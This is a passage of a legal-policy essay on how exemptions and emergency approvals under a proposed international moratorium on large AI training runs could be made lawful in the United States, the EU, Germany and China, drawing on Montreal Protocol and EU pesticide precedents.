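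NRDC first had to show that the exemption was likely to harm its members. The court initially dismissed the case because it thought the risk was trivial. At a rehearing, it considered the lifetime risk, which the EPA put at one extra case of non-fatal skin cancer per 129,000 people and the industry put at one per 200,000. Since NRDC had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the exemption, and let the case proceed.

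NRDC argued that decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol limited what the EPA could lawfully allow. It reasoned that the Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and that the Protocol bans methyl bromide except where the parties decide to permit it.

In August 2006 the court rejected this argument. If the decisions were law, Randolph wrote, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. American courts prefer to read statutes to avoid such constitutional doubts, so the judges treated the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce by negotiation but NRDC could not enforce in court. They also noted that the parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not started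 proceedings against the United States.

Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty between the United States, Germany and France to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would say they had made American law. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, fairly objects that the imaginary treaty doesn't mention speed limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol bans methyl bromide and tells the parties to decide the exceptions. An AI moratorium would resemble the Protocol more than the fuel treaty, because it would also ban something specific and name the body that grants exemptions.

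### What the court left open

The court's holding is narrower than its reasoning, because it decided what one statute meant and did not rule that Congress may never give power to an international body. Randolph wrote that such a body's decisions are not American law "without congressional action", which implies that Congress could give them legal force. A court might then have to face the constitutional question he avoided. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations* also reads the judgment as a warning about delegation, not a ban on it.

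Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep the holding narrow. He stressed that the Protocol contained only an agreement to agree later, and that the parties' decisions filled a gap instead of interpreting unclear words. He left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal when the United States has promised in a treaty to accept its judgments. An AI treaty with an arbitration panel for exemptions would raise that question.

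Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticised the *NRDC v. EPA* judgment in Opinio Juris. He thought the court had overlooked a third possibility, that a decision can bind the United States under international law even though no American court will enforce it. World Trade Organization rulings already work this way. Hollis had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the parties' decisions would have no legal force. If he is right, the United States could violate its international obligations by ignoring a decision, yet still comply with domestic law.

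The parties to the Protocol can "adjust" its limits without any new ratification, and Congress defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include these adjustments. John Knox, commenting on Hollis's article, pointed out that the Protocol makes adjustments binding on all parties, so the court's reasoning would raise the same constitutional doubts about them. Cotter relies on that clause to argue that the exemption decisions were binding too, but this part of his case is weak because NRDC and the EPA had agreed that the decisions were not adjustments.

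### Should courts be stricter when power goes abroad?

American courts rarely object when Congress delegates power to a domestic agency. Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and limits on its authority. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the Supreme Court had struck down two laws for lacking such a principle in 1935 and none since. The Court has even accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest".

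Julian Ku, a law professor whose work Randolph cited, wants more scrutiny of international delegations. His main reason, quoted by Zaring in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*, is that international organisations are "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control". Congress can abolish a domestic agency or cut its budget, but it can't do either to a treaty body. Ku would therefore require exceptionally clear words from Congress before courts enforced such a delegation. Curtis Bradley proposes a presumption that an international body's decisions have no direct effect in American courts. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, finds similar concerns in a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a judgment of the International Court of Justice as binding on Texas courts.

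Edward Swaine, whom Randolph also cited, takes a middle position. He accepts that one country has trouble controlling a body that answers to many, and that treaty commitments are hard to undo. But he also thinks international bodies can usefully check the national government's power, as the American states are supposed to do. The Harvard note goes further and would apply the same lenient test to international delegations as to domestic ones. It argues that the Montreal Protocol's parties could not settle in advance how to phase out methyl bromide, so they could reach an agreement only by delegating the exemptions.

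Drafters of a moratorium would have the same difficulty, since nobody can list in advance every training run that deserves an exemption. They don't need to win the academic argument, though. Congress could easily satisfy Bradley's presumption by passing an implementing statute, and Ku's demand for very clear wording would be only slightly harder to meet.

### Two recent Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much telecommunications companies pay into the fund, using estimates from a private company. Although the Commission rarely changed the estimates, the Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the company only advises and the Commission makes the decision.

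This ruling would help an AI technical body whose findings are advisory. An American regulator could lawfully follow those findings every time, as long as it was free to reject them. Binding findings would be harder to defend. The justices contrasted the fund with a 1936 case about a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court had called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private parties power over companies whose interests conflicted with theirs. An inspector from a rival power has an even clearer conflict of interest, although a foreign government is not a private party.

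Justice Kavanaugh wrote that limits on delegation matter less in foreign policy and national security, where the president has powers of his own. That would favor letting an international body license AI training, since a moratorium would be a matter of national security. But he also objected to giving power to officials whom no elected leader controls, and American voters could not remove a Chinese inspector or the Chinese president who sent him.

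In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Three of the six added that a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear authorisation from Congress, even in an emergency or in foreign affairs. The ruling may not reach far beyond tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Still, it would be rash for a president to join a moratorium without Congress and then use an old, general statute to make American developers seek China's consent.

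### A Chinese signature on an American licence

If Congress did pass a clear statute copying MIRI's two-inspector rule, an American company that the Chinese inspector had turned down could make several arguments in court. The draft doesn't limit the inspector's reasons for refusing, so the company could say that Congress had supplied no intelligible principle. It could cite the coal case, because China gains when American developers fail. It could also argue that anyone with significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed as the Constitution prescribes. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* notes that John Yoo made a similar argument against the Chemical Weapons Convention.

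The government's best reply would be that Congress had forbidden the training, and that China could only decline to lift the ban. Two Supreme Court cases about neighbours show why this matters. In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago rule that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the property owners there consented. It reasoned that because the city could ban billboards outright, it could also let the people most affected waive the ban. In 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people, because the city had no good reason to forbid the home. If the moratorium is justified, an exemption from it looks more like the waiver in the billboard case.

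Congress has also made private business depend on a foreign government's consent. Since the 1980s, American companies have needed the receiving country's written consent to export hazardous waste. The comparison is imperfect because the waste ends up in the country that consents, whereas an American training run could take place entirely within the United States. Supporters of the moratorium would answer that a dangerous model could harm China too.

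A clear statute would therefore have a reasonable chance in court, though judges could still strike it down. Its chances would improve if the treaty limited the reasons for refusal and the Chinese inspector sent his answer to an American official, who then signed or refused the licence. Letting the international body lower the FLOP cap would be legally riskier than giving it power over exemptions, because it would then be creating new prohibitions for Americans rather than deciding whether to relax one that Congress had enacted.

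### The European Union's limits on discretion

European states have already transferred much of their power to the EU, and the EU's court limits how far EU institutions can delegate their powers to others. The rule comes from a 1958 case. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged the charges and won. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's policy choices would then replace the institution's own.

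The court applied this Meroni doctrine less strictly in January 2014. An EU law had given the European Securities and Markets Authority power to ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion. The court disagreed, because the agency could act only when a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. The agency also had to consult other bodies, its bans lapsed after three months unless it renewed them, and anyone affected could challenge them in court.

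Those cases concerned delegation inside Europe, but in 1977 the court considered a plan for an international fund, shared with Switzerland, to take surplus barges on the Rhine out of service. It objected to other parts of the plan but accepted the fund's power to make decisions, because the fund's statute defined that power so precisely that it was purely executive.

An AI body that could exempt any training run its director considered safe would probably have too much discretion under EU law. The body would be more likely to be lawful if it had to check each run's purpose against a permitted list, its security against a set standard, and the results of specified tests. The EU could also have the European Commission sign the final decision. Partly because of Meroni, it already does this for medicines, where the Commission signs the decision after the European Medicines Agency has given its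 advice.

European judges would also want the hospitals to have a remedy. In 2008 the EU's court annulled European measures that implemented UN sanctions against a Saudi businessman, because he had no chance to see or answer the evidence against him. If an international body refused the hospitals an exemption because of secret evidence, the EU might be unable to enforce the refusal without giving them at least a summary of that evidence.

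### Germany's open door

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is unusually open to international bodies. Article 24 allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to them by an ordinary law. The European Patent Office, which is not part of the EU, already uses such powers to examine inventions and grant patents that have effect in Germany. An international body that licensed AI training there would therefore not be the first to grant legal rights to private applicants.

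The Federal Constitutional Court has set limits, however. Parliament must know roughly which powers it is giving away, and the new body can't be free to extend them. The body must protect basic rights to a standard broadly comparable with Germany's, and no transfer may touch the core of the constitution, which includes democracy and human dignity. In 2019 the court accepted the European Central Bank's supervision of German banks, on the condition that the ECB kept strictly within the tasks that EU law gave it.

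A procedural mistake can also block a treaty. In February 2020, Germany's constitutional court annulled the country's approval of a European patent court because the Bundestag had passed it without a two-thirds majority, with only about 35 members present. Parliament approved the agreement with the necessary majority later that year, but the mistake contributed to years of delay. The two-thirds rule applied because the patent court was closely tied to the EU, so an independent AI body might not need that majority. A cautious government would seek it anyway.

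Article 24 provides for transfers to international institutions, so a veto for one foreign state fits it less well. Skipping the transfer can also leave Germany liable for accidents. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany while a Swiss company was controlling the airspace, killing 71 people. A German court ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable because it had never validly handed over this task. A Chinese inspector in Frankfurt should therefore act for the treaty's technical body, under a German law that specifies the inspector's powers.

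### China: few legal obstacles, few legal guarantees

China's constitution doesn't specify the rank of treaties in domestic law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and officials and courts then mostly apply the Chinese laws and regulations that implement them. Some statutes require courts to prefer a treaty over domestic law in certain civil cases, but no general rule lets a company or a foreign state enforce a treaty against a ministry.

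China could therefore set up an exemption system quickly. The State Council, China's cabinet, could issue a regulation requiring a licence for large training runs and making the licence depend on foreign consent. It did something similar for the Chemical Weapons Convention, issuing rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, before China ratified the treaty. No Chinese court can strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so a developer would have little hope of overturning the system through a lawsuit.

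The same features make the promise less reliable. The government could change the regulation as easily as it issued it, and judges would not stop it from licensing a run without consent. The 2023 Law on Foreign Relations also bars applying treaties in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests, and officials could cite that clause to refuse an inspector entry. Chinese law would give other states no remedy, so they would have to rely on verification and the threat of leaving the agreement.

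### Three ways to write the law

The most promising solution is a domestic licence that a national regulator must refuse unless the international body consents. This would leave all the coercive power with domestic officials. The hospitals would apply to their own regulator, which would forward the request to the international body. The regulator could still refuse the licence if the body consented. If it refused because the body had not consented, the hospitals could ask a national court whether it had followed the statute.

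In the United States, the wording would have to be more direct than the Clean Air Act's, because a phrase such as "consistent with the treaty" could fail as it did for NRDC. The statute should make each licence invalid until the treaty's council has consented to that specific training run. It should also establish who can sue if the regulator ignores this requirement. People who fear a disaster might struggle to show that they were likely to be harmed, since nobody can estimate a model's danger as precisely as the EPA's expert estimated skin cancers. A competitor that had obeyed the ban would find this easier, because American courts often accept lost business as an injury.

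Legislators could instead approve each exemption by statute. This would answer nearly every objection about democracy and suit a handful of very large runs. But Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, and approving 200 requests a year would take 400 laws over the same period. Congress could put all of a year's exemptions into one law, though applicants would wait six months for it on average. It couldn't save time by letting one chamber veto exemptions, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

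A treaty could also fix the criteria for exemptions in detail. That would supply the intelligible principle American courts look for, the clear limits Meroni requires and the defined powers the German court wants. But detailed criteria go out of date. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, which would compound to a factor of 243 in five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP when the states signed the treaty.

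The international body would need some power to update the figures, which raises the problem of delegation again. As a compromise, each parliament could adopt the criteria as they stand on a given date and vote on later changes. Congress did this for methyl bromide when it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. The treaty could let the body tighten the criteria for exemptions at once but require parliaments to approve any relaxation, so the stricter rule would stay in place if legislators were slow to act.

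None of these solutions binds a legislature permanently. Edwards quoted an earlier ruling that Congress can "denounce treaties if it sees fit", and Germany's Constitutional Court has held that a later statute can override a treaty within Germany. Either country's legislature could therefore pass a law exempting a favoured developer. Other states could treat this as a breach of the treaty, but the developer's licence might still be valid in the courts of its home country.

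### The easiest design for each constitution

National approval is the easiest design in all four legal systems, because the official who decides already holds power under domestic law. The systems differ on which of the other two designs comes next:

| Legal system | Easier of the two other designs | What the law would need |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint approval | A clear statute, with an American official signing each licence |
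| European Union | International approval | Narrow criteria and a right to go to court |
| Germany | International approval | A law that transfers defined powers to an international institution |
| China | Joint approval | A domestic regulation that makes licences depend on foreign consent |

Joint approval suits the United States slightly better because an elected president would instruct the American delegate and so share responsibility for every exemption. The objections to a Chinese veto would remain, however, and if the United States also required a domestic licence, approval by an international body would come almost as close to what American courts accept. European law favours a body that applies written criteria and gives reasons, because judges can review its decisions more easily than a vote by governments. China's preference for joint approval is more political than legal, since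 a veto protects the sovereignty that the 2023 law emphasises.

A treaty could require every state to ensure that no training run above the cap starts without the agreed consent, and let each state write its own law to achieve this. Each state should publish its law before the moratorium takes effect so that the others can check whether it would work.

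## Emergency and provisional approval

Even a lawful exemption procedure may be too slow for an epidemic. On the earlier assumptions, the hospitals would wait between six and about ten weeks before they could start training, depending on the design. If a new lung disease were spreading and their model could help doctors recognise it on scans, the hospitals would want to start within a week.

A treaty could provide for emergency approval, which is a faster decision by fewer people, or provisional approval, which lapses unless a larger body confirms it. Either can exist without the other. For example, the UN committee on North Korea gave members two working days to object to requests for COVID-19 aid, but nobody had to confirm the approvals later. Combining the two makes sense for AI because a hurried decision is more likely to be wrong.

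Faster approval can't shorten the training, which would take six weeks on 2,000 chips, and a cyberattack might be over by then. Defenders could often do better by adapting an existing model, which is much quicker. The hospitals' chips could do 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training, half of what MIRI's draft allows, in about 17 hours. But even this would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, so in many emergencies getting those signatures quickly would help more than raising the cap.

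### The thirty-day clause

If inaction would pose a security risk, MIRI's draft lets the Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. To stay in force after thirty days, a change needs approval from the Executive Council, where either the United States or China can veto it.

The clause works well for tightening the rules. If the technical body found a training method that made models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could lower the cap the same day. If the Council then disagreed, developers would have lost a month.

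However, the clause mentions only "changes", without specifying whether they may raise or lower the cap. A Director-General could raise it during an attack by arguing that failing to train a defensive model is also dangerous inaction. MIRI probably doesn't intend this, since it says in its commentary that the agreement will resist short-term pressure to relax the limits. The draft also leaves unclear whether a Council member could veto the change immediately or would have to wait until the thirty days had passed.

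A higher cap would apply to every developer, including those with no part in the emergency. The most computation a developer could do before the Council had to vote is

number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds in thirty days.

An H200 in a well-run project performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds:

| H200 chips | Computation in thirty days | Time to train the hospitals' model |
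|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 43 days |
| 20,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.3 days |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 21 hours |

If the Director-General raised the cap far enough, the largest of these data centres could complete a run a hundred times the ordinary limit before the change lapsed. Under another rule in the draft, a state that discovers a run above the limit must halt it until the technical body approves it. This rule would stop an unfinished run on day 30 but would not remove a finished model.

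Negotiators should therefore let the Director-General use this clause only to tighten limits. They should handle urgent training through a carve-out for one named run. The carve-out needs no vote, but it should have an expiry date.

MIRI's draft has a looser emergency rule for moving chips. A government must normally give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, but it can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable if safety or security requires it. This is reasonable because the owner can move the chips back.

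### Twenty tonnes of methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol also lets a government act before other states have judged its request. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* allows a state facing an emergency to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it has notified the Secretariat. The Secretariat and the treaty's experts then evaluate the use against the criteria for ordinary exemptions. The next meeting of the parties reviews it and can give guidance on future emergencies, including whether 20 tonnes is the right limit.

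This is emergency approval but not provisional approval, because the farmer has already used the gas by the time of the review. The small cap limits the damage. Governments requested 18,700 tonnes in ordinary exemptions for 2005, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024), so one emergency would have added about 0.1 percent to that total.

The cap has since become generous compared with ordinary requests. The only ordinary request for 2025 was for 2.85 tonnes, for a strawberry nursery in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Notice to anyone engaged in the use of methyl bromide* (2017) still gave the limit for a single emergency as 20 tonnes, seven times as much. A fixed emergency allowance in FLOP would also become looser as algorithms improved, so it should shrink every year unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged.

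It is unclear how often governments have used the methyl bromide clause. TEAP's report charts the ordinary requests and exemptions since 2005 but has no section on emergency use. An AI treaty should require a public register of emergency approvals, so that other states can see how often each government has used the power.

### An emergency every spring

European pesticide law limits the duration of emergency approvals rather than setting a fixed cap on quantity. A member state may authorise a product for up to 120 days "because of a danger which cannot be contained by any other reasonable means" (law quoted in Lythgo and Gardi, 2021, *Information session to present the work done by EFSA*).

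Governments have used this power for neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. The EU banned outdoor use of three of them in 2018 and declined to renew its approval of a fourth in January 2020. Sugar beet growers wanted to keep using them against aphids, which spread plant viruses. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* lists 17 emergency authorisations that 11 countries granted for beet in 2020 and 2021. That may understate the total, because the European Commission's original request to EFSA covered 21 authorisations for 2020 alone, according to EFSA's *Pesticides*.

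The 120-day limit did not stop governments from granting a new authorisation the next season. Belgium, one of the 11 countries, had already authorised neonicotinoids for the 2019 season. France passed a law in December 2020 allowing them for up to three seasons, and granted authorisations in 2021 and 2022. Aphids return every spring, so a government can easily describe the same problem as an emergency each year.

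The Commission asked the food safety authority whether the authorisations were justified. For each pest, governments had to list the pesticides already authorised and every available method that did not use insecticide (Seed World's *Neonicotinoids*, 2021). In November 2021, after farmers had sown the beet, the authority found all 17 authorisations justified (Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids*). The campaign group PAN Europe objected that governments had not properly justified them and that the finding would encourage more authorisations. It also called the assessment method "flawed" and argued that it favoured chemicals over other ways of controlling pests.

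The Commission can forbid a country from repeating an authorisation. It did this to Lithuania and Romania in 2020 for some uses of neonicotinoids, after the food safety authority had reviewed authorisations from 2017. The EU's Court of Justice set a much firmer limit on 19 January 2023, in a case that campaigners and a beekeeper had brought against Belgium. It ruled that a government can't use the emergency power to allow seeds treated with neonicotinoids when an EU regulation has expressly banned them. Within days, France dropped its plans to allow them in the 2023 season.

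The ruling came about four years after the Belgian authorisations. An AI treaty should settle the same question in advance by listing what cannot be approved even in an emergency, such as training a model to improve other AI systems. It should also require a second request for the same purpose to go through the ordinary procedure. If the hospitals expected to need a new model every winter, they could apply in the spring.

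The European test of "other reasonable means" would be worth copying. It would require hospitals seeking an exemption to explain why they couldn't adapt an existing model. The treaty should also limit emergency approval to events that outsiders can confirm, such as an epidemic declared by the World Health Organization. Otherwise a government could call a rival's new model an emergency to justify training its own.

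### When the model outlasts the permission

Farmers stop applying a pesticide when its authorisation ends, even if residues remain in the soil. But a finished AI model works as well after its permission lapses as before, and nobody can reliably undo its training. It is also easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the hospitals' 50-billion-parameter model would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be transferred in 80 seconds at 10 gigabits a second.

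Provisional approval can become permanent in practice. If the full approving authority votes after doctors have started using the model, few delegates will want to take it away during an epidemic. The authority should therefore vote before training ends, when stopping would waste only computing time.

A time limit alone doesn't guarantee this. In thirty days the hospitals would complete about 70 percent of their run, but a developer with 20,000 chips could finish the same run in less than a week. The treaty should instead limit how much computation a developer may do before confirmation.

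### A provisional run for the hospitals

The hospitals' run wouldn't exceed the ordinary cap of 10^24 FLOP until about two weeks after it began. They could start under the rules for smaller runs while the authorities considered the rest. For example, the treaty could divide the run into three equal stages:

| Total computation | Day of training | What the hospitals need before this stage |
|---|---|---|
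| Up to 10^24 FLOP | 1 to 14 | The approvals for an ordinary monitored run |
| Up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 to 29 | Emergency approval, a second state's consent and satisfactory tests |
| Up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 to 43 | Confirmation by the full approving authority |

If the hospitals got their first approvals in five days, they would complete the second stage around day 34. If the ordinary decision came on day 42, as under national approval, they would pause for about a week and finish around day 57 instead of day 84, saving nearly four weeks. No full-size model would exist before the ordinary decision.

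The total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would also be the emergency cap. The cap should include all earlier training of the same model, or a developer could use several emergency approvals to train a larger model. A state should have only one emergency run at a time.

At the end of each stage, inspectors would test a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, inside the hospitals' data centre. They might miss a dangerous ability, or the model might acquire one only in the last stage. A model stopped after one stage would probably be less useful than one whose training was planned to end there, because developers choose training settings to suit the length of the whole run.

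The second state's consent is a check on domestic bias, but it has to come quickly. MIRI's draft already gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to clarify the matter, so a five-day deadline for consent seems realistic. The hospitals can train for two weeks before they need this consent, which leaves time to ask a substitute if the first state asked doesn't answer. If each state has an 80 percent chance of answering in time, a substitute raises the chance of getting an answer to 96 percent.

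The treaty should assign the second state by rotation and make its refusal final. Otherwise the hospitals' government could look for a state willing to consent, just as developers could look for a willing regulator if there were separate ones.

Choosing the second state is harder when the emergency involves a rival. If the United States believed that China was behind a cyberattack, it would not ask China for permission to train a defence, because the request would reveal American weaknesses. China would not trust the consent of an American ally. A neutral country could approve the second stage, with China informed immediately and still able to veto the third. The United States might reject even this and train the model outside the treaty, but it would have had a lawful way to start under the treaty.

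Custody means controlling who can copy or use the model. The hospitals' regulator and the technical body could each hold half of its decryption key, so that neither could release the model alone. Clinics would send their scans to a monitored data centre and receive short written answers. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, copying the model through that connection would take more than nine days. MIRI notes that slow connections between chips can also let them run a model but not train one. The other governments would not need a copy, since under the draft they can't obtain a model they did not train unless its owner agrees.

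These arrangements would suit the hospitals better than an army or an intelligence agency. A government under cyberattack might want to run its defensive model on secret networks that inspectors can't access. Once the model left the monitored data centre, its approval would no longer be provisional in practice, so the full approving authority should consent before the transfer.

If the authority refused confirmation, inspectors could watch the hospitals erase the checkpoints and backups. The inspectors could not prove that nobody had kept another copy, so the reliability of deletion depends on how well the copies were controlled beforehand. The hospitals would also keep what they had learned about training such a model. If the authority had not yet decided by the deadline, the inspectors should seal the latest checkpoint rather than have it deleted, so that the hospitals could resume later.
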